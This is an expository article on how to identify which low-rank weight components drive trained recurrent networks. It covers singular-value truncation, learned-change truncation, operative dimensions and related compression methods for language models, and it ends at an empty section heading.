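# Identifying the Low-Dimensional Weight Components That Drive Trained Recurrent Networks

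## Recurrent networks, their weight matrices and what a component is

A recurrent neural network is an artificial neural network whose units feed back on one another, so its activity at one moment depends on its activity just before. This feedback gives the network a memory and makes it suitable for tasks that unfold over time. Engineers have used recurrent networks to process sequences such as text. Neuroscientists train them on the tasks they give to laboratory animals, then study the trained networks as models of brain circuits. An advantage of these models is that researchers can inspect every connection. Training adjusts the connection strengths until the output is right, but it doesn't show how those strengths produce the output.

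The recurrent weight matrix of a network with N units is a table with N rows and N columns that lists the strengths of the connections among them. In *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022) studied networks of 100 units trained on two simple tasks and found that fewer than ten dimensions account for over 95% of the variance in activity. This means that the units mostly rise and fall together in fewer than ten independent patterns. The weight matrices of the same networks spread over nearly all of their hundred dimensions, so they could support activity in any direction. One way to find out which part of such a matrix a network relies on is ablation, which requires defining what counts as a piece of the matrix, then removing a piece and measuring what changes without retraining.

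### The network equation

Most of the research uses one standard model:

τẋ = −x + Wr + Bu + σ, with r = tanh(x) and z = Yr

The state x is a list of N numbers, one for each unit, and ẋ is its rate of change. The function tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1, and these values form the activity r, the signals that the units send out. The entry of W in row i and column j is the strength with which unit j acts on unit i, so the product Wr, the recurrent input, is what the units receive from one another. The external inputs u reach the units through the input weights B, σ is random noise, and the readout weights Y combine the activity into the output z.

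The time constant τ sets how quickly the state changes. In the networks of Krause and colleagues, τ is 10 milliseconds and the simulation advances in steps of 1 millisecond, so at each step the state moves, noise aside, a tenth of the way towards Wr + Bu. The units affect one another only through the term Wr. A part of W that contributes nothing to Wr at the states the network visits therefore has no influence on the network's behaviour, however large its entries are.

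### Rank, spaces and singular components

Multiplying a list of activities by W gives a list of recurrent inputs. The column space of W is the set of directions in which these inputs can point, or the directions W can write to. The row space is the set of directions W can read from, and activity perpendicular to it produces no recurrent input. Both spaces have the same number of independent directions, called the rank of W. A matrix of random numbers practically always has full rank, N.

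The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into rank-one pieces:

W = s₁w₁v₁ᵀ + s₂w₂v₂ᵀ + … + s_N w_N v_Nᵀ

The vectors w₁, w₂ and so on have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and the same holds for the vectors v. Each piece, called a singular component, computes the projection vᵀr, which measures how far the activity r extends along the reading direction v. It then multiplies this number by the singular value s and writes the result along w.

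For example, a two-unit network could have a weight matrix W with rows (3, 3) and (1, −1). The first singular component of W is the matrix with rows (3, 3) and (0, 0), which adds the two activities and sends three times the sum to unit 1. The second has rows (0, 0) and (1, −1), and it sends the difference between the activities to unit 2. The singular values are 3√2 and √2, about 4.24 and 1.41. Researchers usually measure a component's share of the matrix by its squared singular value, so the first component's share is 18/20, or 90%. Removing the second component reduces the rank to one. The column space is then the line along which only unit 1 varies, and the row space is the line along which the two activities are equal.

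Suppose instead that the activity is (0.5, −0.5). Its entries sum to zero, so the large component contributes nothing, and the whole recurrent input, (0, 1), comes from the component that accounts for 10% of the matrix. A component's effect therefore depends on its size and on whether the activity has a part along the component's input direction.

Rank counts every direction equally, however weak, so theorists often prefer a measure that gives weak directions less weight. *Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) uses the effective rank, the number of dominant rank-one components. In the nonlinear networks it covers, the dimension of the activity depends only on the variance and effective rank of the connections.

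### Fixed points and the two recurring tasks

A fixed point is a state at which ẋ is zero, so a network that reaches it stays there. If nearby states flow towards it, it is an attractor; if they approach along some directions and leave along others, it is a saddle. At a slow point the state moves, but so slowly that the drift hardly matters over a trial. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, showed how to find all of these in a trained network. They defined q(x) = ½|F(x)|², where F(x) is the velocity ẋ, and searched for states where q is zero or very small, starting from states the network passes through during the task. Close to such points the dynamics are nearly linear, so one can calculate the directions in which a disturbance grows or dies away. Some networks have a line attractor, which is a line of attracting fixed points. An input can push the state along the line,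 and the state stays there after the input ends, so its position can store a running total. Trained networks usually have only an approximate line attractor, made of slow points. Sussillo and Barak trained one 100-unit network to average the last two pulses it had received, and it developed a two-dimensional sheet of slow points, with one dimension for each number it had to store.

Much of the evidence on weight components comes from two tasks. One is context-dependent integration, which goes back to *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* by Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013). They trained two macaque monkeys to judge either the direction of motion or the colour of a cloud of dots, depending on a cue, and then trained a recurrent network on an analogous problem. In the version that Krause and colleagues use, two noisy sensory inputs run for 750 milliseconds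 while a context input marks one of them as relevant. The network must add up the relevant input over time, ignore the other, and report whether the average was positive or negative. The noise at each moment is at least twice as large as the signal, so the input at a single moment is not enough to determine the answer. In Mante and colleagues' network, both inputs entered at the same strength in either context, so the recurrent dynamics had to select the relevant one. In these dynamics, they found an approximate line attractor for each context, ending in two stable attractors that correspond to the two choices.

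The other task is sine-wave generation, which Sussillo and Barak introduced. A constant input takes one of 51 levels, and the network has to produce a sine wave whose frequency depends on the level. For each level, they found a fixed point in the middle of their 200-unit network's oscillation, unstable in two dimensions and stable in the other 198. The state spirals in the unstable plane, and the rotation rate predicted by the linear approximation closely matched the target frequency. The activity is low-dimensional because disturbances in the 198 stable directions die out, so the computation happens in the remaining two.

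### The low-rank theory

These analyses describe how the state moves but do not identify which entries or components of W cause the motion. The idea that a small part of the matrix might be responsible took its present form in Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic's *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (2017; published in *Neuron* in 2018). They noticed that several independent methods of designing networks produced similar matrices. Hopfield networks, which store memories as attractors, gain one rank-one term for every memory. Methods that train only a readout and feed its output back into a random network add one rank-one term for every feedback loop. They therefore studied matrices that are the sum of a random part and a structured, low-rank part P.

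The simplest P has rank one. Two lists of N numbers, m and n, determine it completely: its entry in row i and column j is mᵢnⱼ/N. Leave the random part aside for the moment and multiply P by the activity. The recurrent input to unit i is

mᵢ × (n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + … + n_N r_N)/N = κmᵢ

The factor κ is a single number shared by all N units. The recurrent input equals κm, so it always lies on the line along the fixed vector m. The vector n determines which patterns of activity move the input along this line, and how far.

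The state soon ends up on the same line. Split x into a part along m and a remainder. With no external input, nothing feeds the remainder, and it decays to almost nothing within a few multiples of τ. What is left is x = am for a single number a, and N equations shrink to one:

τȧ = −a + (1/N) Σ nᵢ tanh(amᵢ)

When a is small, tanh(amᵢ) is close to amᵢ, and the right-hand side becomes (c − 1)a, where c = (n₁m₁ + … + n_N m_N)/N is the overlap of the two vectors. If c is between 0 and 1, activity fades with a time constant of τ/(1 − c). For example, if τ is 10 milliseconds, an overlap of 0.9 gives a time constant of 100 milliseconds. An overlap very close to 1 lets fast units hold a running total that fades slowly. If c is larger than 1, the silent state is unstable, and in the networks that Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic analysed, activity settles into one of two opposite states, which can store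 a binary choice.

An external input adds another direction, so the activity of a rank-one network with one input pattern stays in a plane. Valente, Pillow and Ostojic (2022) explain in *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs* that a rank-R network without noise explores at most R dimensions plus one for each input. This makes it possible to design a network on paper. To get a response to stimulus A and none to stimulus B, Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic set n equal to the input pattern of A and m equal to the readout weights. Stimulus A then drives activity along m, where the readout detects it, while B leaves κ at zero. Two such rank-one terms, with contextual inputs that raise or lower the threshold for a response, were enough to perform a version of context-dependent integration.

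The random part scatters activity into the other directions, and if it is strong enough, it makes the activity chaotic. The theory still predicts the average behaviour, provided the network is large, the entries of P are small (of order 1/N), and P is statistically independent of the random part.

### Trained networks without a rank constraint

Keeping only the largest singular components of any matrix gives a low-rank approximation of it. Based on this, Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic conjectured that in recurrent networks generally, the low-dimensional structure in the connections determines the low-dimensional dynamics and the computation. They called this a working hypothesis and added that more work was needed on when a low-rank network can replace a full one.

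A low-rank weight matrix confines activity to a few dimensions, but a full-rank matrix can also produce low-dimensional activity. The networks of Krause and colleagues had low-dimensional activity even before training, when their weights were random and of full rank. Observing low-dimensional activity therefore cannot show that a low-rank piece of W generates it, or identify which piece does.

According to *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026), later research on low-rank networks either builds the connections by hand or studies how such structure emerges from training. In *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020) took the second approach. They trained 256-unit networks on three neuroscience tasks, let gradient descent change any entry of the matrix, and separated the trained matrix into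 the random starting weights W₀ and the learned change ΔW. Adding between two and ten components of ΔW to the intact W₀ was enough to bring the error below 5% of its initial value. That looks like the structure the theory assumes, a random part plus a low-rank part.

But the assumption that W₀ and ΔW are independent does not hold for these networks. When Schuessler and colleagues shuffled the entries of W₀, which keeps its statistics but breaks its relation to ΔW, performance collapsed in all three tasks unless the starting weights had been very weak. In a simplified linear network, the dependence arises because the first change that learning makes is a rank-one matrix whose two vectors are both multiplied by (I − W₀)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. ΔW is therefore fitted to the particular W₀ the network started with.

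Valente and colleagues trained full-rank networks on a context-dependent decision task, then fitted new, low-rank networks to the recorded activity. A fitted network of rank one reproduced the activity and solved the task. When they instead truncated the original matrix to its largest singular components, they had to keep 4 or 5 to do as well, and far more under some training settings. The rank-one equivalent is a different network, so finding it does not show which part of the original W performs the task.

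Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, observe that researchers have often treated everything beyond the low-rank part of the weight matrix as residual complexity. They consider this reasonable for many fairly simple tasks, such as categorisation, timing or choosing between discrete actions. It is much less safe when small errors add up over time or when inputs differ from those the network was trained on.

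## Removing components in order of size

The simplest way to look for the components that matter is to assume that the largest ones do. The test lists the singular components of W from the largest singular value to the smallest, keeps the first k and deletes the rest:

W_k = s₁w₁v₁ᵀ + s₂w₂v₂ᵀ + … + s_k w_k v_kᵀ

The network then performs its task with W_k in place of W, without retraining. Repeating this for every k from 1 to N gives a curve of error against rank. If a handful of large components were enough to perform the task, the error would fall to the full network's level within the first few ranks and stay there.

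Size is a good criterion to start with because, of all matrices of rank k, W_k is the closest to W, measured by the sum of squared differences between their entries. However, a matrix that is close to W in this sense may not make the network behave as W does.

### Almost every component was necessary

Krause and colleagues ran this test on their 100-unit networks. They measured error as the squared difference between output and target, averaged over time, and counted a network as reaching "original performance" if its error was at most four times that of the full network. Their example network for context-dependent integration needed 88 components to meet this threshold, and their example for sine-wave generation needed 86. The result was similar for sequential MNIST, in which the network receives an image of a handwritten digit one pixel at a time and has to identify the digit. A 200-unit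 network classified 94% of the digits correctly and needed more than 175 components to keep that accuracy.

The smallest components these networks needed are tiny. In a random matrix with 100 rows and columns, the 13 smallest components hold only about 0.2% of the squared weight, which is the sum of the squared singular values. The networks started from such random matrices, and training changed the distribution of their singular values very little. The integration network with only its 87 largest components therefore kept roughly 99.8% of its squared weight but still did not perform well enough.

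As components were added back, the error jumped at particular ranks rather than falling steadily, and those ranks differed between networks. At some ranks, restoring a component increased the error.

### How one component reversed a choice

Krause and colleagues examined one upward jump in error in a network trained on context-dependent integration. They sorted the trials into eight conditions by context, correct choice and whether the two sensory inputs agreed. The error rose sharply between k = 60 and k = 61 in two of these conditions.

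In the full network, the state started near the centre and moved to an endpoint on the right for choice 1 or on the left for choice 2. With 60 components, it followed nearly the same paths. With 61 components, the paths for both conditions led to the left endpoint, so the network gave the wrong answer whenever choice 1 was correct.

To find the cause, the researchers switched off the inputs and the noise, started both reduced networks at the slow points of the full network and let them run briefly. The short paths show where the recurrent connections alone push the state. The two networks differed substantially only in the region the state crosses at the start of a trial. This difference was enough to send the state towards the wrong endpoint, and the later dynamics could not correct its course.

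A network with a single dimension shows how a small change can do this. Take a rank-one network in which every entry of m is 1 and every entry of n is 1.5, so that its state a follows

τȧ = −a + 1.5 tanh(a)

This network has two stable endpoints, at about 1.3 and −1.3, and an unstable point at 0. A state that starts at 0.02 ends near 1.3. Suppose an extra component adds a constant −0.015 to the recurrent input, which is about 1% of the recurrent input at the endpoint. The unstable point shifts from 0 to 0.03, above the starting state, so the network ends near −1.3 and gives the opposite answer.

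The full network contains the 61st component and performs well, so the jump at k = 61 does not show that this component is harmful. Some of the 39 smaller components must offset its effect in the full network. How much a component appears to matter in this test therefore depends on which other components are present, and so on the order of removal. Krause and colleagues concluded that the change in output error is a poor measure of a component's importance, and that its effect on the dynamics at each state would be a better one.

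### Why size is a poor guide

The recurrent input that a truncated network loses, at a state with activity r, is

(W − W_k)r = s_{k+1}(v_{k+1}ᵀr)w_{k+1} + … + s_N(v_Nᵀr)w_N

The input lost by deleting a component depends on its singular value s and on the projection vᵀr of the activity onto its reading direction. If the activity were equally strong in all directions, the projections would be the same size on average, and deleting the components with the smallest singular values would lose the least input. But nearly all of a trained network's activity lies in fewer than ten dimensions.

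In a 100-dimensional space, a random direction has on average a tenth of its squared length inside any given ten-dimensional subspace. So if the reading directions of the singular components are unrelated to the activity, almost every component carries a small share of the signal. A computation that needs only a few dimensions is then spread thinly across the components, and removing components by size cannot separate it from the rest.

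Krause and colleagues thought their result could be explained either by this kind of misalignment or by the task requiring a high-dimensional part of W. Truncation by size cannot distinguish between these explanations, because for each k it tests only one of the many possible sets of k directions. The network needs 88 components when they are restored in order of size, but it might need far fewer if the directions were chosen better. There was reason to suspect this because the structured part of the network that Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic designed for a version of the same task has rank two. To test the explanations, Krause and colleagues then ranked directions by how much removing them changes the network's next step, which gives the operative dimensions.

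Research on language models supports the view that a component's size does not always predict its effect. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compared the weight matrices of three pretrained models, BERT, Pythia and Llama, with the pattern of singular values that a purely random matrix would have. Some matrices departed from this pattern at both ends, with some singular values too large and others too small. At both ends, the reading directions lined up with the main directions along which the activity entering the layer varied, while in the middle of the range they mostly did not. Removing groups of components from BERT and Pythia did the most damage when the groups came from the parts of the range that departed from the random pattern.

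Weilun Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, gives an even clearer case. The unembedding is the last matrix of a language model, which turns its internal state into a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. In ten models, Xu changed the state along the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values, and compared this with changes of the same length in random directions. The scores moved less than under the random changes, as the small singular values imply, but the predicted probabilities changed several times as much.

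A prediction often depends on the difference between the scores of two leading candidates. After "She poured the milk into the", both "cup" and "glass" are plausible, and a small change in that difference can reverse the model's choice. The smallest directions of the unembedding carry a large share of such differences, so truncating it by size disturbed the scores less than a random truncation did but made the predictions worse. The integration network fails in a similar way at k = 61, where the outcome also depends on a small difference.

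### The starting matrix sets the rank

The high rank of W comes mostly from how the researcher initialised it. Krause and colleagues repeated the training on context-dependent integration with starting matrices of several different ranks, using 20 networks for each. The rank changed little during training. Networks that started with a low-rank matrix generally ended with one, and those that started with a full-rank matrix kept it. All of them learned the same task, so the rank of a trained matrix is weak evidence of what the task requires.

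The starting rank also affects how a network learns. Researchers call training "lazy" if the network's internal representations change little as it learns the task, and "rich" if they change substantially. In experiments with recurrent networks, *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) found that training was richer from low-rank starting matrices and lazier from high-rank ones. According to the paper, this is because a network with a high-rank matrix has more capacity to encode the task before training, so changing its representations helps less.

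If most of W is left over from initialisation, it makes sense to set that part aside and ask how many components training added.

### Truncating only the learned change

Schuessler and colleagues truncated the learned change ΔW by component size and left the random starting weights W₀ untouched. They used three tasks, one of which was a version of context-dependent integration. In the flip-flop task, the network receives short positive or negative pulses on two channels and has to store the sign of the last pulse on each. In the third task, it receives two pulses separated by a delay and has to indicate, after a further delay, which was larger.

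They varied the strength g of the starting weights, whose entries had variance g²/N. The most informative comparison with Krause and colleagues is the case g = 0, where the network starts without recurrent weights. Then W = ΔW, so truncating the learned change is the same as truncating the whole matrix. Keeping only the largest components reduced the error to about zero at rank 2 for the flip-flop task, rank 4 for context-dependent integration and rank 6 for the comparison of pulses. Training on these tasks can evidently produce a matrix whose largest components are enough to perform the task, as long as the network starts without random recurrent weights.

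With random starting weights, ΔW remained low-rank, and two to ten components were still enough. The number rose with g in the flip-flop task and changed less in the other two. But the learned change was a small part of the matrix. The size of W₀, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared weights, is g√N, or 14.4 for a network of 256 units with g = 0.9. It grows with the network, whereas the size of ΔW did not. Stronger starting weights also made ΔW smaller and learning faster, until they made the activity chaotic.

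### Why the learned change has low rank

Schuessler and colleagues explained these results with a network simple enough to solve on paper. It is linear, so the activity equals the state, and it has one constant input with weights m and one output with readout weights w. The network has to bring its output z to a target value ẑ. After a long trial it settles at a fixed point, where the output is

z = wᵀ(I − W)⁻¹m

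Gradient descent changes W in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For this output, the rate of change is

(ẑ − z) × (I − Wᵀ)⁻¹w × mᵀ(I − Wᵀ)⁻¹

The expression is a number multiplied by a column vector and a row vector, so it is a rank-one matrix at every moment. It has this form because the network has a single input and a single output. Gradient descent can change all N² entries, but the error depends on them only through the path from m to w.

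The vectors change as W changes, so successive steps could still add up to a matrix of higher rank. To see how fast this happens, the researchers expanded ΔW in powers of the learning time. The largest singular value grows in proportion to the time and the next one in proportion to its cube, so the second stays small early on. For a target of 0.5 and starting weights of zero, their formulas give about 0.41 for the largest singular value and 0.01 for the next at roughly the time the network should reach the target. Learning stops before further components have grown because the error that drives them is gone.

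The starting weights enter through the matrix B = (I − W₀)⁻¹, which can also be written as a sum:

B = I + W₀ + W₀² + W₀³ + …

Each additional power of W₀ represents one more pass through the random connections. An input signal passes through B before it reaches the learned component, and the component's output passes through B again before it reaches the readout. The first learned component is ẑBᵀwmᵀBᵀ, so its input and output directions match the effect of B on the signals entering and leaving it. Each match amplifies the signal by a factor of β = 1/(1 − g²), for a total of β². The network therefore learns faster by a factor of β² and needs a ΔW smaller by a factor of β.

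The amplification depends on the particular W₀ present during learning. Shuffling its entries removes the matches, and the theory predicts that the output then falls to 1/β² of the target, which is 41% for g = 0.6 and 4% for g = 0.9. Simulations of the linear network followed this general pattern, with sizeable deviations for large targets. The pattern also agrees with the collapse in performance after shuffling in the nonlinear networks.

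Sometimes a network cannot learn a task without its starting weights. Schuessler and colleagues trained linear networks to produce an oscillation, using the same vector for the input and the readout. An oscillation requires a matrix of at least rank two. Without starting weights, gradient descent could only build on the one shared vector, so learning failed. Networks with random starting weights W₀ succeeded because W₀ turned that vector into others that learning could use.

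This theory covers linear networks, and nonlinearity may create further directions for learning. It still accounts for the main findings in the nonlinear networks. The learned change has low rank because the task has few inputs and outputs, and it works properly only when added to the initial weight matrix.

### Two tests in the same network

Results as different as 88 components and fewer than ten can come from the same network, depending on whether the test truncates the entire weight matrices or only the learned change. Schuessler and colleagues ran both tests on a two-layer LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores and forgets. Each layer had 256 units, and the network was trained to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. When they truncated the learned change and kept the random weights, ten components per matrix were enough to reach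 the final accuracy. When they truncated the entire matrices, they had to keep more than half of the components to get close to that accuracy.

Truncating ΔW measures how much training added to the matrix, while truncating W measures how much of the trained matrix the network needs when components are removed in order of size. A network with W₀ intact and ten learned components still has a full-rank weight matrix, so its success does not show that a small part of W can run the network. It also does not show how much of W₀ the computation uses. The collapse after shuffling shows that the computation uses some of W₀, but shuffling replaces the whole starting matrix at once, so it cannot identify which part.

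The counts are not directly comparable. Schuessler and colleagues accepted 5% of the error before training, and Krause and colleagues accepted four times the error after training, which can be a much stricter limit if the network has learned the task well. The two groups also used different training algorithms and network sizes. The LSTM is better evidence for the contrast because both of its counts come from the same network and use the same measure of accuracy.

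To compress the network, one can store only a few components of ΔW and the seed of the random number generator, because a computer can regenerate W₀ from the seed. Reducing ΔW to a few components helps less with interpretation, because the remaining network still contains a full random matrix whose role nobody has explained.

### Learned changes that resist truncation

The tasks so far have few inputs and outputs, and the theory suggests that this is why the learned change has low rank. In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, Yongzhong Xu (2026) tested truncation on small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer has no recurrent matrix and passes information through a stack of layers, each with several weight matrices. Xu trained the models to compute x + y, x × y and x² + y² modulo 97, meaning the remainder after division by 97. Xu used 15 training conditions,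 with three model sizes and five strengths of weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step. Every model answered more than 97% of unseen problems correctly.

Xu then truncated the learned change in all the matrices of the shared layers at once and left the input embeddings and output layers as trained. With 50 components per matrix, the changes kept about 88% of their squared weight, but accuracy stayed at chance, about 1%. It began to recover at around 80 to 100 components. With 64 components, accuracy ranged from 3% to 87%. It was generally lower in models trained with stronger weight decay, although the distribution of singular values was almost the same in all of them. Networks that keep almost the same share of squared weight can therefore differ widely in accuracy.

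These models did learn along few dimensions in another sense. Xu saved the weights at many points during training, treated each saved model as one long list of numbers, and looked for the main directions in which this list had moved. Between two and six directions were enough to restore 95% of the original accuracy on all three calculations. Learning along so few directions does not guarantee low-rank weights, because each direction specifies a change to every matrix in the shared layers, and the change to any one matrix can have full rank.

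The comparison with recurrent networks needs some care, partly because truncating 12 or 24 matrices at once lets errors accumulate from layer to layer, and because of weight decay. With the strongest decay, which removed 0.1% of each weight per step, the smallest model took about 25,000 steps to learn the tasks. Over that many steps, decay alone reduces a starting weight to almost nothing. ΔW, the difference between the final and starting weights, then includes the entire random starting matrix with its sign reversed, which has full rank whatever the network has learned. Xu's measurements fit this explanation, since about half of the components were needed to hold 90% of the squared weight of ΔW, as expected for a square random matrix. In the networks of Schuessler and colleagues, the starting matrix stayed in place, so ΔW was a cleaner record of learning. Truncating the transformers' final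 matrices instead of ΔW would help show how much of the difference between the two kinds of network comes from the tasks.

Other work also suggests that richer tasks lead to higher rank. *Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* notes that in large networks trained on simple tasks, a few large components often stand out from a random background. In networks trained on real-world tasks, by contrast, earlier measurements suggest that singular values decline smoothly, with many components of significant size. The paper proposes that tasks with high-dimensional inputs, or many tasks in one network, could produce a rank that grows in proportion to the number of units. No theory yet explains how training would do this. In experiments with navigation agents, Hawes and Nolan found that accurate localisation required components beyond the dominant few.

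*Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* also finds a smooth decline in the singular values of the wiring of a fruit fly's central brain, a matrix of 18,028 neurons. It measures how concentrated the squared singular values are with the participation ratio, which here gives the effective number of components as a fraction of the number of neurons. The ratio is 0.18 for the fly and 0.5 for a random matrix, so the fly's connections are much more concentrated than random ones, but they still have more than 3,000 effective components. Because the decline is smooth, there is no gap between large and small components, and the singular values don't show where to cut.

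## Operative dimensions: ranking components by their effect on the dynamics

Krause and colleagues define operative column dimensions, which are directions that W writes to, and operative row dimensions, which are directions that W reads from. They rank the directions in each set by how far removing one shifts the network's next state. The column dimensions have an exact formula, which also gives the best possible truncation by one measure. The row dimensions require a numerical search and are harder to interpret.

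### Choosing the states

The effect of removing a direction depends on the network's state, because the recurrent input Wr depends on the activity. The method therefore starts by choosing the states at which to measure the effect, called sampling locations. Krause and colleagues take them from the paths that the full network follows during its task. For each input condition, they run 20 trials with different noise, average the states at each moment, and pick points at equal time intervals along the average path. Context-dependent integration has eight conditions with 15 points each, for a total of 120 sampling locations. For sine-wave generation, they use 11 of the 51 input levels with 11 points each, for a total of 121. For sequential MNIST, they use 3,950 states from 50 individual trials, because averaging all the trials with the same digit worked slightly worse.

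An average path can pass through states that no single trial visits. For example, if half the trials in a condition go left and half go right, the average runs down the middle. Krause and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call their choice of locations "somewhat arbitrary".

### From one direction to a ranking

Let a be a direction of length one. Removing it from the column space of W gives

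Ŵ = W − a(aᵀW)

The row vector aᵀW lists how strongly each unit drives the network along a. Subtracting a(aᵀW) from W removes this drive, so the output of Ŵ has no component along a but is otherwise the same as the output of W. If a points along the axis of a single unit, the subtraction sets to zero the row of W that holds all the recurrent connections onto that unit.

The rest of the procedure has five steps:

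1. Start the full network and the network with Ŵ at the same sampling location, without noise, and advance both by one time step. The distance between the two resulting states is the shift Δf.
2. Find the direction a that makes Δf as large as possible. This is the first local operative dimension at that location.
3. Search again among the directions perpendicular to those already found, up to N times.
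4. Repeat this at every location, multiply each local dimension by its Δf, and put the results side by side as the columns of a matrix L.
5. Compute the left singular vectors of L, q₁, q₂ and so on, in order of their singular values. These are the global operative dimensions.

A direction ranks high if it has a moderate effect at many locations or a very large effect at a few. The reduced-rank network then runs with

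(q₁q₁ᵀ + q₂q₂ᵀ + … + q_kq_kᵀ)W

in place of W. With Q_k as the matrix whose columns are the first k dimensions, this is Q_kQ_kᵀW. The procedure uses neither the target output nor the readout weights, so nothing in it directly requires the reduced network to perform the task.

### The formula for column dimensions

The search in steps 2 and 3 turns out to be unnecessary for the standard network. The decay term and the external input are the same in both networks and cancel, so the difference between the next states is

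(dt/τ)(W − Ŵ)r = (dt/τ) a(aᵀWr)

where dt is the time step. Since a has length one, the shift is

Δf = (dt/τ)|aᵀWr|

In these networks, dt/τ is 0.1. The product aᵀWr measures how far the recurrent input extends along a, so it is largest when a points in the direction of Wr. The shift is zero for every direction perpendicular to Wr. Each location therefore has only one local column dimension, Wr, and finding it takes one matrix multiplication. Because Wr changes gradually with the state, neighbouring locations give similar directions. Krause and colleagues found that distant locations usually give nearly perpendicular directions, so the local results need to be combined.

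Let R be the matrix whose columns are the activities at the sampling locations. Scaled by its shift, each local dimension becomes 0.1Wr, so apart from columns of zeros

L = 0.1WR

The factor 0.1 does not affect the ranking. The global operative column dimensions are therefore the left singular vectors of WR, which are the principal components of the recurrent input, computed without first subtracting the mean. Keeping the mean is appropriate here because subtracting it would remove any recurrent input that is the same at every state, and W still has to produce that input.

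The formula also limits the number of column dimensions. Suppose all the sampled activities are linear combinations of m patterns p₁ to p_m. Then every recurrent input is a linear combination of the m vectors Wp₁ to Wp_m, so there are at most m column dimensions. They need not lie in the same subspace as the activity, because W can map one set of directions to another. The limit applies to any weight matrix, trained or random, so whenever the activity is low-dimensional, a small set of column dimensions is enough to reproduce the recurrent input at the sampled states.

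In practice the limit is less strict than it looks, because the last 5% of the variance in the state can be spread over many dimensions beyond the few main ones. The tanh function also bends a flat set of states into a curved set of activities, which takes up more dimensions. With 120 locations and 100 units, WR can still have full rank, so the relevant property is how quickly its singular values fall.

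### An example with three units

In a network with W = diag(2, 1, 0.5), each unit is connected only to itself, with strength 2 for unit 1, 1 for unit 2 and 0.5 for unit 3. These connections are also the singular components, and the largest accounts for 4/5.25, or 76%, of the total squared weight.

Suppose the network visits two states, with activities (0, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.3, 0.4). Unit 1 is silent in both, so the largest component has no effect. The recurrent inputs are (0, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.3, 0.2), and their squared lengths sum to 0.38. The operative dimensions are the eigenvectors of (WR)(WR)ᵀ. For units 2 and 3, this matrix has rows (0.34, 0.06) and (0.06, 0.04). Its largest eigenvalue is about 0.352, and the corresponding eigenvector across all three units is q₁ ≈ (0, 0.98, 0.19). This direction accounts for 0.352/0.38, or 92.5%, of the squared recurrent input.

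| Matrix used | Squared weight kept | Squared recurrent input lost |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular component | 76% | 100% |
| Two largest singular components | 95% | 10.5% |
| First operative column dimension | 19% | 7.5% |
| Two operative column dimensions | 24% | 0% |

One operative dimension preserves the recurrent input better than the two largest singular components, although it keeps a fifth as much of the squared weight. The example also shows that reducing the matrix can introduce connections that the original network lacks. With only q₁, the rows of the matrix are about (0, 0, 0), (0, 0.96, 0.09) and (0, 0.19, 0.02), so units 2 and 3 now act on each other, which they do not do in the original network. An operative dimension is a pattern across units, so it would be a mistake to read single entries of the reduced matrix as connections that the network uses.

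### The best truncation at the sampled states

Truncation by size stays closest to W itself, while truncation by operative column dimensions gives the smallest error in the recurrent input. More exactly, among all matrices W′ of rank k or lower, Q_kQ_kᵀW minimises

‖WR − W′R‖²

which is the squared error in the recurrent input, summed over the sampling locations. The proof is short. If W′ has rank k, then W′R has rank k at most. The closest matrix of that rank to WR consists of its k largest singular components, and this is exactly Q_kQ_kᵀWR. The remaining error is the sum of the squares of the singular values of WR that the truncation drops.

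Engineers who compress language models minimise the same quantity. A layer of such a model multiplies its incoming activations, X, by a weight matrix, W, and replacing W with a low-rank matrix, W′, saves memory and computation. *SVD-LLM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) chooses W′ to minimise ‖WX − W′X‖, using activations recorded on sample texts, which have the same role as the sampling locations in a recurrent network. The method finds a square matrix S with SSᵀ = XXᵀ, drops the smallest singular values of WS, and multiplies the result on the right by S⁻¹.

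This procedure differs from that of Krause and colleagues but gives the same matrix. Since (WS)(WS)ᵀ = (WX)(WX)ᵀ, WS and WX have the same left singular vectors. Truncating WS therefore gives Q_kQ_kᵀWS, and multiplying by S⁻¹ leaves Q_kQ_kᵀW. In *COALA*, Parkina and Rakhuba (2025) proved that this simpler form is optimal and wrote that they had found no earlier version for inputs of this kind. In *Swift-SVD*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) also derived it, with rows and columns exchanged, and calculated it from the covariance of the layer's outputs. Krause and colleagues had used the formula in 2022 for a different purpose, after asking which direction most affects the next step.

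The form without S⁻¹ is more practical when activity is low-dimensional, because XXᵀ is then singular or nearly so, and inverting S is impossible or magnifies rounding errors. *SVD-LLM V2* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2025) tested the original procedure on two matrices from a language model with 8 billion parameters. The procedure failed on one matrix and missed the theoretical minimum on the other. A recurrent network whose activity lies mostly in ten of 100 dimensions would cause the same difficulty, but computing the operative dimensions requires no inversion.

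The criterion can also make a large difference in language models. Wang and colleagues removed 20% of the parameters of LLaMA-7B and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The original model scored 5.68 on a collection of Wikipedia articles. Truncation by size raised this to 20,061, while their method raised it to 7.94. The difference can be much smaller if training has already concentrated the singular values. In *Spectral Weight Decay*, Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026) trained a 124-million-parameter model with a penalty that concentrates them, then compressed it by a factor of about 1.4. Its prediction loss rose by 0.036 with truncation by size and by 0.020 with the method of Wang and colleagues.

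### Dependence on the sampled states

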